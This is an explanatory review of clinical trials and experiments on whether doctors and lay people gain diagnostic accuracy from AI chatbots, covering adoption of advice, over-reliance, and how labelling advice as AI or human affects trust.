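The scoring may also have favoured a chatbot. Physicians could earn up to four points per diagnosis for listing the findings for and against it, and together these points made up more than half of the total. The final diagnosis was worth two points, or about a tenth. A chatbot can list findings exhaustively in seconds, while a physician with ten minutes per case has to type them. A physician who took the right diagnosis from GPT-4 but listed only the main findings would have scored well below GPT-4 without rejecting any of its advice.

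The results for the final diagnosis alone lean further towards a benefit. The odds of a diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0. If that estimate were right, a physician who reached such a diagnosis in 70% of cases unaided would reach one in 82% with GPT-4. The trial was too small to establish or rule out a benefit of that size.

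### Standalone diagnosis since 2023

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same six cases to o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, which scored a median of 97%. Both models scored so close to the maximum that six cases are too few to tell which is better, and the interval for the difference runs from −19 to 28 points.

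In a test on 79 real emergency cases, published in *Science* in April 2026, OpenAI's o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases from the information available at triage, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two attending physicians. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich of Mount Sinai, who was not involved in the study, says the open question is how to bring such a model into clinical work so that it improves care.

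Newer systems can also gather the information themselves. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with eight physicians in 150 simulated consultations in Polish, where each had to question an invented patient before diagnosing. The physicians' top-ranked diagnosis was right in 57% of cases. The four general-purpose models ranged from 67% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 79% (Kimi K3), and a specialised system called Doctorina reached 82%. When a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list counted, the physicians did slightly better than two of the general-purpose models. Most of the researchers work for Doctorina's maker.

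Microsoft's diagnostic system, which decides what questions to ask and what tests to order, shows a larger gap. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that it solved 83% of its cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials solved 36%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the more than 300 cases as highly unusual and confusing, so the gap would probably be much smaller in an ordinary clinic. Still, physicians who benefit as little from a chatbot now as those in 2023 did are missing out on more help than those physicians were.

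### Where the answers could have gone missing

Physicians may have failed to benefit from GPT-4's accuracy because they didn't ask it, asked badly, didn't read its answer, or read the answer and disagreed. Only the last of these is the kind of resistance to advice that the dermatologists with sliders showed.

Physicians' failure to consult GPT-4 explains little of why they did no better with it. Transcripts are available for 22 of the 25 physicians who had GPT-4, and all 22 used it. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) examined these transcripts, which cover 95 completed cases, in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*. In each of four of the six cases, one or two physicians didn't use the chatbot, so physicians skipped it at most eight times in total.

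The trial's researchers tended to think the doctors did no better with GPT-4 because they asked it bad questions. Advisory Board (2024) quotes Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, as saying that only a fraction of the doctors realised they could paste in the whole case and ask for a complete answer. Many used the chatbot like a search engine.

Siden and colleagues tested this idea by sorting the cases by how much the physician had told GPT-4: the whole text, selected passages, a summary in the physician's own words, or a short query. They expected physicians who supplied more of the case to score higher, but no approach did better than the others, either in these transcripts or in those from the same group's later trial on treatment decisions. Pasting the whole case and writing a short query were the two most common approaches.

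This counts against the idea that GPT-4 merely lacked information. If pasting the case produced answers that would score 92% and physicians adopted them, the physicians who pasted should have scored noticeably higher than the others. Either their requests produced worse answers than the researchers' prompt did, or physicians failed to use much of what was good in the answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because physicians chose their own approach and may have pasted the cases they found hardest. Siden and colleagues also didn't check whether GPT-4's answers were correct, and they couldn't reliably classify how physicians worded their requests.

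A transcript shows what appeared on the screen, but not whether the physician read it. The physicians spent about nine minutes on each case, including reading the case and filling in the grid. Siden and colleagues interviewed 22 physicians who had worked through sample cases with GPT-4, and two of them found the answers they got when they pasted in a case too wordy to help much.

The interviews also show a kind of resistance that experiments with fixed advice could not detect. Physicians often typed short queries when they already knew how they would answer and needed only a few facts. One wanted to see whether the data supported an existing idea and "not have a computer give me a diagnosis initially". Another summarised a case to avoid "outsourcing all of my thinking". A physician who asks only about a detail never learns whether the chatbot would have disagreed with the diagnosis. This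 resistance can't be selective, because the physician declines the advice without knowing what it would be.

If experience made physicians more resistant, residents should have gained more from GPT-4 than attendings. They did, by about 3 points compared with 0.5, but the groups were too small to support a conclusion. Physicians who used chatbots at least monthly appeared to gain 5 points, which would fit the idea that querying a chatbot is a skill, but there were too few physicians to conclude that either.

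### Why the trial yields no adoption rates

Calculating an adoption rate requires the physician's first answer, the chatbot's advice and the physician's final answer. Goh and colleagues collected only the final answer in a form they could score. The transcripts contain the chatbot's answers, which differ from one physician to the next, but nobody has published an assessment of them. The physicians did not record a diagnosis before opening the chat, and their queries hint at what they were thinking only when they named a suspected disease instead of just pasting in the case.

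The control group can't fill the gap, because it shows only how physicians perform on average without GPT-4. Suppose, for simplicity, that the scores were shares of right answers: 74% for physicians alone, 92% for GPT-4 and 76% for physicians with GPT-4, with independent errors. Each of these physicians would gain the same two points:

- One sees GPT-4's diagnosis every time and adopts 8% of its right corrections and none of its wrong ones.
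- One also sees it every time and adopts 11% of opposing answers, whether right or wrong.
- One adopts whatever GPT-4 recommends but asks it for a diagnosis in only one case out of nine.

The first physician is selective but extremely reluctant, the second is indiscriminate, and the third doesn't resist advice at all. The trial can't distinguish them. Doing so requires a design like that of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), in which 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions and the model was wrong on some of the questions.

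### Lay people with accurate chatbots

If expertise made the physicians resist GPT-4, people without medical training should have found it easier to benefit from a chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial with such people, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two scenarios each, from a set of ten. Each scenario described an everyday medical problem, such as a persistent headache, as if the participant were the patient.

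Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses.

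| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

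The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with chatbots. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

Unlike Goh and colleagues, the researchers could see roughly where accuracy was lost. On average across the three models, 95% of responses included a relevant condition when the researchers pasted in the problem, but only 69% did when a participant described it. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Small differences in wording also affected the models' responses. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

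At least as much accuracy was lost after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. In about half or more of those conversations, the participant's final answer did not include one. Of the conditions that the models suggested, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those that participants listed at the end. The participants had no professional judgement to defend, yet they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

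The gap between the models and their users in naming conditions may overstate the failure. Bean and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Each response gave exactly one course of action, and on that measure the models alone beat their users by a much smaller margin, which was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

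The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient and consulted the same chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far better than the real participants but 34 points below the chatbots when they were given the full text. So turning a written case into a conversation can lose much of a model's accuracy even when no human is there to resist its advice. Some of this loss may come from instructing the simulated patients to use lay language and keep their messages short.

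People with no expertise also failed to benefit from accurate models, so a doctor's failure to benefit is not in itself a sign of expert resistance. The physicians may still have failed for different reasons. They knew which findings mattered, many of them pasted in the whole case, and they did no worse than their control group. Unlike most of the lay participants, they also had a diagnosis of their own that they might prefer to the chatbot's.

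In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to an accurate model did not make physicians more accurate. The researchers let participants use GPT-4 however they liked, because many health systems were then giving staff chatbots with little or no training in how to use them.

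## Later trials of AI help for diagnosing doctors

On 30 November 2023, while that trial was still running, Goh, Gallo and several colleagues started another. Physicians could again use GPT-4 however they liked, but most of the questions were about treatment and testing instead of diagnosis, and this time GPT-4 helped.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) reports a trial with 92 physicians (67 attendings and 25 residents). Each had an hour for up to five cases based on real patients. The cases unfolded in stages, as they would in a hospital. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so access to it gave physicians about nine tenths of what they could have gained by submitting its answers. In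 the diagnosis trial, access gave physicians about an eighth of that possible gain.

### Why treatment advice might be easier to take

A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but several treatment plans can be reasonable for the same disease. The researchers give the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to come back, a later biopsy for someone who will, and repeated scans for someone with a short life expectancy. A physician who learns from a chatbot that the patient might not return can add that to the plan and keep the rest, whereas accepting a different diagnosis means giving up one's own.

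The trial's results count against this explanation, although it is plausible. GPT-4 raised scores by 12.1 points on the questions that asked for diagnoses, compared with 6.1 on the management questions. The intervals are wide, but the physicians showed no special reluctance to take diagnostic advice.

The two trials may also disagree less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the diagnosis trial ran from −4 to 8 points, so a true benefit of 4 or 5 points would fit both results. The trials differed more in how well GPT-4 did alone. It beat unaided physicians by 16 points in the diagnosis trial and by 7 in the management trial, so physicians had less to gain from it on treatment and could match it while accepting less of its advice.

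The scoring probably helped too, because graders gave credit for good suggestions and took nothing off for bad ones. A physician who copied every idea GPT-4 offered could gain points but not lose any. Longer answers scored higher, and adjusting for length cut the benefit to 3.7 points. That adjustment may go too far, because a chatbot can help by reminding a physician of things to write down.

For the same reason, the scores can't show whether the physicians distinguished good advice from bad. An exploratory analysis of harm offers a little evidence. Graders judged that 12.7% of answers from physicians with GPT-4 had a medium or high likelihood of harm, compared with 14.3% of answers from those without it. The physicians don't seem to have followed much dangerous advice, but GPT-4 may have given them little.

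### Seeing the AI's assessment first or second

In a third trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis again with a different workflow. They used the same six cases and scoring as the original diagnosis trial. They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4, so physicians only had to paste in the case to get a ranked list of five diagnoses and seven next steps. The system could then produce a synthesis, a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with its own, marked where they agreed and criticised each one.

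The 70 physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 27 of them to see the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system, and could revise their answers after reading its response.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
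| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's median score was 89.5%, and the paper's abstract gives 90%. Physicians who saw the AI first and those who saw it second both did significantly better than physicians with ordinary resources. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly from each other or from the AI's. The first group gained about four fifths of the AI's advantage, and the second gained a little over half.

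Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, because the physicians' baseline and GPT-4's own score were both close to those in the original trial. That is reasonable, but no comparison group used ordinary GPT-4, and the participants were different. About 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial by the researchers' count. The physicians who saw the AI second also got another look at each case, which could have raised their scores a little even without AI.

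Whatever the cause, these physicians did not resist the AI's advice much. The final diagnosis and next steps were together worth up to four points. After physicians saw the AI's response, that score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In 61 cases they already had full marks before seeing it, so the score rose in about 60% of the cases where it could. All 14 physicians who typed only the case and their answers into the system still revised something.

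The ratio of 52 to 12 is weak evidence of selectivity. When an AI is much more accurate than its users, even users who accept its advice at random will improve more often than not.

#### When the AI repeats the doctor's view

When physicians answered first, their answers also influenced the AI. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), quotes the researchers' instruction that the system complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". The system often failed to do so. In 48% of the 29 cases examined in which a physician had answered first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. Lists that the AI had produced for the same cases without seeing any physician's answer included all three in only 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

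A list of five diagnoses that repeats the physician's three has room for only two new ones. A physician who sees their own diagnosis on the list may also take it as an independent second opinion, when the AI has partly copied it. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made a similar mistake by double-counting evidence they shared with the AI.

If the AI shifts its advice towards the physician's first answer, resistance is harder to study, because the usual experiment assumes that the advice doesn't depend on that answer. There are fewer disagreements to count, and an expert who would have rejected an independent opinion never gets one. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. This may be partly because the AI's opinion was less independent when it came second. But the physicians may also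 have relied more on an opinion they saw before forming their own, which helps when the AI is as accurate as it was on these six cases but would hurt when it is wrong.

### The same mistake with and without the AI

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examines what happens when such an AI is wrong. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the doctors had no help, not even a search engine. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

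The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was right in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it, a significant difference after adjustment. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the assistant was often wrong. Its top suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see its suggestions, and in 29 of those 51 the doctor's first diagnosis was the same wrong one.

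Over-reliance doesn't explain all 29 of the 51 cases, because some of those doctors would have made the same mistake without seeing the assistant's advice. The assistant and the doctor heard the same conversation, and symptoms that mislead a language model often mislead a doctor in the same way. To find out how many mistakes would have happened anyway, the researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the consultations where doctors couldn't see it. It was wrong in 47 of them, and the doctor independently made the same mistake in 19.

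That is a rate of 40%, compared with 57% when doctors saw the suggestion. At the lower rate, about 21 of the 29 matching errors would have happened anyway, which leaves about eight attributable to the AI. Even those eight are uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a fivefold increase in the odds of a matching error when doctors saw the suggestion (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 0.89 to 5.19).

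The published counts allow a similar comparison for right advice:

| | Doctor saw the AI's suggestion | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: doctor made the same mistake | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| AI wrong: doctor put the right diagnosis first | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| AI right: doctor put the same diagnosis first | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

The middle row is an inference. It assumes that whenever a doctor and the AI were both right, the doctor counted as agreeing with the AI.

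Showing doctors the AI's suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 17 points, whether it was right or wrong. But there was more room for change when it was wrong, because 60% of doctors disagreed with it then without seeing it, compared with 36% when it was right. If seeing a suggestion never drives doctors away from it, they adopted about half of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice that they would otherwise have disagreed with, so they seem to have been modestly selective.

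The middle row is less reassuring because the share of doctors who put the right diagnosis first fell from 30% to 12% when the AI was wrong. The wrong advice therefore seems to have misled three in five of the doctors who would otherwise have been right. The share who made some other mistake hardly changed. Wrong advice was at least as persuasive to doctors who would have been right as right advice was to doctors who would have been wrong.

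Both calculations depend on differences of eight or nine consultations, so neither is conclusive. The assistant also suggested questions to the doctors who could see it and then analysed the answers, so it may have made errors on somewhat different cases in the two groups. Asking each doctor for a diagnosis before the suggestions appeared would have given a clearer measure, but it would have interrupted the consultation that the researchers wanted to imitate.

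### Certified software that saved time

Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model already on the market and certified by the European Union for medical use. Their trial, ALLIANCE, ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to Philipps University Marburg's registration, *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*. It recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, to diagnose three rare rheumatic diseases from short case descriptions. Half could use Prof. Valmed. The other half could use any resource except a language model, according to a copy of the registration on Syfrah.

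The software saved time but did not improve accuracy more than ordinary resources did. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that physicians took 94 seconds per case with the software and 206 without it. All the physicians gave a diagnosis before and after getting help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share of cases in which the leading diagnosis was right rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources.

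This resembles the null result from the original GPT-4 trial, but the cause must be different. Prof. Valmed working alone got the leading diagnosis right only 33.3% of the time, the same as the physicians who used it, so they had no better answers to reject. On a list of three diagnoses, the physicians were slightly more accurate than the software (49.2% compared with 47.6%). These results are roughly what one would expect if the physicians had copied its answers.

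Matching averages don't prove that the physicians copied the software. If their errors were independent of the software's, physicians who started at 22.2% would also reach 33.3% by adopting 60% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. But an exploratory analysis using the physicians' first answers found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, which points towards copying. Accepting all the right advice and none of the wrong would have brought the physicians to about 48%, so to improve further they needed to judge the advice better rather than accept more of it.

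A better model might have changed the result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three rheumatology cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those with traditional resources, and they outperformed the model alone. The comparison between the trials is loose because the cases and participants differed, but it shows that a null result in one trial is weak evidence of how doctors would respond to more accurate advice.

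### An emergency tool that doctors stopped opening

Physicians in the ALLIANCE trial consulted the AI and largely followed it, but doctors in a busy emergency department made less and less use of a tool with a much better record. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes the tool, SHAKED, which was built on several language models and available to one of two parallel emergency units for four weeks. According to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Use still fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

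Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. If that effect is constant, a doctor who opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift will open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which fits the decline within a shift but doesn't readily explain why use also fell from week to week, since fatigue should lift between shifts. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that the output was sound but told them little they didn't know. The latter would fit the finding that patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

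Leaving the tool closed isn't evidence that a doctor disagreed with the AI, because the doctor couldn't know what it would have suggested. A doctor who opens the tool, reads the suggestion and ignores it still counts as a user. The rate of use and the two adoption rates measure separate steps, and a low rate at either step can keep an accurate AI from helping.

Doctors use AI willingly when it fits their work. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey in which physicians' use of AI rose sharply during the year, including for clinical decisions. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that built an assistant into its electronic records. Over five months, more than half of clinicians used it at least weekly, but mostly to find information and draft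 notes, which seldom requires a doctor to accept a contrary opinion.

Doctors who leave a tool closed can be sensibly selective, if they open it when they most need it. The emergency doctors had about three times the odds of using SHAKED when a case involved a radiology consultation. In the simulated consultations in Madrid, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. Those figures are surely exaggerated, because the researchers defined hard cases as those the unassisted doctors got wrong, and each case had only about three unassisted consultations. But if the pattern is real, doctors could skip the AI on easy cases without losing accuracy.

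Doctors can have difficulty knowing which cases are easy. Before the physicians in the ALLIANCE trial consulted Prof. Valmed, their average confidence was 39%, but their accuracy was 22%. Doctors who are that overconfident, and who consult an AI only when they feel unsure, will not consult it in many of the cases where they are wrong.

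## The same medical advice labelled as AI or as human

Doctors who don't open an AI tool reject its advice without knowing what it is. Doctors who open the tool but trust its advice less because it came from a machine are similarly indiscriminate, since the "AI" label appears on every case and doesn't show which answers are wrong. Researchers can measure this loss of trust by showing all the doctors the same advice and randomly telling some that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from a person. Because the advice is identical, a consistent difference between the two groups must come from the label.

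The label is random, so it is unrelated to whether the advice is right. A doctor who trusts advice less when it is labelled as AI will therefore reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. For example, a doctor with a d′ (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) of 1 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice adopts 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice. If the AI label makes this doctor stricter by a quarter of a standard deviation, the rates fall to 60% and 23%. The label could make doctors more selective only if it prompted them to check the advice more carefully.

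The method compares responses to two labels, so it can't detect a doctor who ignores advice under both. The national security professionals came close to doing this, giving advice little weight whether they believed it came from people or from an algorithm.

### Radiologists told that a colleague or an AI had read the X-ray

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor reviewed eight cases online, each with an X-ray, a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Some read that the suggestions came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that they came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions put the source's record "on par with experts in the field". In fact, human experts had prepared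 all the advice. Two of the eight suggestions each doctor saw were wrong.

The doctors rated the advice on scales from 1 to 7 and said whether they agreed with the diagnosis. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if the doctor agreed with correct advice or disagreed with wrong advice. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another still counted as correct.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
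|---|---|---|
| Points lost in the rating for the AI label | 0.53 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Points lost in the rating for being wrong | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Agreed with right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Accepted both wrong suggestions | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both wrong suggestions | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The agreement rates follow from the last two rows and from the published gaps in accuracy between right and wrong advice.

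Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than a human. The drop was nearly the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so the resistance in their ratings was indiscriminate. The content of the advice still affected ratings about twice as much as the label did.

The label had no significant effect on the diagnoses. If it had made radiologists check the advice more carefully, they would have been more accurate whether the suggestion was right or wrong. If it had made them reject more advice indiscriminately, they would have been less accurate when the suggestion was right and more accurate when it was wrong. Neither pattern appeared reliably in either group, but each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

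Wrong advice misled both groups of doctors, whether it was labelled as AI or as human. It misled them especially often when the real problem was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors are known to miss things. But the doctors gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, so these figures do not measure how often they adopted it.

Gaube and colleagues also describe some doctors as consistently susceptible to wrong advice and others as consistently critical of it, but two wrong suggestions per doctor are too few to establish that. If every radiologist had an even chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, a quarter of them would have accepted both and a quarter would have rejected both, which is close to what happened. None of the traits the researchers measured, including years of practice and attitude to AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

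Most of the radiologists were young, too. More than two thirds were between 25 and 34, so the result says less about senior specialists.

### Low ratings for advice that doctors followed anyway

The radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague, but they followed it about as often. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought.

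The questions may explain some of it. Two of the four in the rating were about the adviser rather than the advice: how much the doctor trusted CHEST-AI or Dr. Johnson, and whether they would consult that source again. A radiologist may prefer to consult a colleague, who can answer questions, and still accept the AI's diagnosis.

The form also let doctors accept the suggested diagnosis with one click but required them to supply another diagnosis to reject it, and the whole study was meant to take 10 to 15 minutes. This would have raised acceptance under both labels and could have hidden some reluctance that radiologists would act on in their ordinary work.

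Gaube and colleagues report that doctors often accepted wrong advice but felt less confident when they did.

A survey in which doctors say they distrust AI is therefore weak evidence that they resist its advice. Attitudes can still matter, because in the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists who trusted the AI more took more of its advice. But this difference between doctors doesn't show that labelling advice as AI changes what a given doctor does.

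Even the low ratings disappeared in a follow-up. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed 222 physicians advice that was always correct, again randomly labelled as AI or human. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the difference was negligible, at 0.02 points among radiologists. Radiologists were more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labelled as AI, by 0.32 points on a 7-point scale.

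Radiologists in the first experiment may have rated the AI lower because they caught it making mistakes, while forgiving Dr. Johnson the same ones. They would then have been responding to evidence, but unevenly. Attitudes to AI may also have changed between the two experiments, or the second may have attracted different doctors. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some doctors only correct advice and others a mix of correct and incorrect advice, under both labels.

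### Doctors who treat the two labels alike, or prefer the algorithm

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, the senior doctors who teach at medical schools. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from.

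These doctors adopted AI and human advice at the same rate, so the AI label did not make them more resistant. This does not show whether they were selective, because doctors who follow every recommendation, good or bad, would also adopt both at the same rate.

In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues asked clinicians to judge from written cases whether patients were about to die. The clinicians gave advice more weight if they thought it came from a prognostic algorithm than if they thought it came from another clinician.

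The task may matter. Doctors know that forecasting death is hard and that colleagues often get it wrong, so they may readily believe that a formula does better. Radiologists reading an X-ray are doing what they trained for, and may see less reason to think that a machine would do better. The lay participants in Logg and colleagues' photograph task also preferred the algorithm, so neither experts nor lay people always prefer human advice.

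### Psychologists who guessed who had written the advice

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found a far stronger prejudice. They took readers' questions and experts' answers from a Swedish newspaper's mental health column and had GPT-4 answer the same questions. Then 43 clinicians (40 psychologists and three psychotherapists) read the answers in pairs without being told who had written which. They rated each answer from 1 to 5, guessed its author and chose the one they preferred in each pair.

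| Average rating | Written by AI | Written by an expert | Believed to be AI | Believed to be an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |

When the clinicians guessed whether the AI or an expert had written an answer, they were right 45% of the time, no better than chance. They rated the AI's answers at least as highly as the experts', but in about 94% of cases they preferred the answer they believed an expert had written.

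Franke Föyen and colleagues read this as a bias towards expert advice. But nobody assigned the labels at random, so clinicians could have believed an answer was human because they rated it highly. A clinician who found one answer warm and the other flat, for example, may have concluded that a person had written the warm one. This would also explain why the guesses were, if anything, slightly worse than chance. Clinicians often preferred the AI's answer, so those who credited their favourite to an expert would often be wrong.

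A comparison with randomly assigned labels suggests that much of the gap arose in this way. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants who were not clinicians rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathic when it was labelled as AI. The effects were a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, whereas the psychologists' gap in emotional empathy was almost two. The people and the texts differed, but it seems very unlikely that a guess about authorship had seven times the effect of an explicit label.

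The psychologists still showed a kind of prejudice. If they inferred the author from the quality, they must have assumed that good advice comes from people, which was wrong for these texts. The study can't show whether this assumption would lead them to reject good advice they knew came from an AI.

### Losing colleagues' respect

Doctors may also have a social reason to avoid AI advice, whatever they think of its quality. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues surveyed clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American hospital group, in 2024. The 276 who completed the survey each read one of three versions of a story in which a physician recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was the same in every version, but the physician either used no AI, used generative AI as the main decision-making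 tool, or used it only to verify their decision.

| Average rating of the physician | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (out of 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (out of 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience provided (out of 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The same clinicians considered generative AI somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and more useful if their institution had customised it (4.96).

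Part of the penalty is reasonable. If an AI made the decision, a good recommendation is little evidence of the physician's own skill, and a rater who can't judge that skill might choose a score near the middle of the scale, such as 3.79. The penalty for verification is harder to justify. The physician who used AI this way scored almost a full point lower than the one without AI, despite having reached the same decision and then checked it with AI.

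Yang and colleagues did not include a physician who asked a colleague for help, so some of the penalty may be for needing help at all. They also measured only opinions of an imaginary physician, so their data do not show that fear of looking incompetent makes real doctors reject AI advice. If it does, the resistance will be indiscriminate, because the loss of respect comes from being seen to use the AI, whether or not the AI is right. The resistance should also be stronger on a ward, where colleagues can see who relies on the tool, than in an anonymous online experiment. Experiments such as the one with CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson may therefore understate it.

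Patients may add to the pressure on physicians not to use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults judged physicians who used AI to be less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The differences were small, but they appeared even when the physician used AI only for administrative work, which doesn't affect the quality of a diagnosis.

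### When the source is evidence

A doctor who knows nothing else about an adviser should consider the adviser's record. Suppose a dermatologist is 70% sure that a mole is harmless and an adviser calls it malignant. If the adviser is right 80% of the time on both kinds of mole, and the adviser's errors are independent of the dermatologist's, the probability that the mole is harmless falls to 37%. If the adviser is right only 65% of the time, it falls to 56%. The dermatologist should change the diagnosis in the first case and keep it in the second, although the mole and the advice are the same.

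So a label is reasonable evidence to the extent that it correctly indicates accuracy. The radiologists in the first X-ray experiment had little reason to discount the AI's advice on this basis, because they had read that both sources performed as well as experts. They might have doubted that claim. A model can do worse at a hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in its training data, and a radiologist who has seen this happen has some reason to trust Dr. Johnson's record more than CHEST-AI's.

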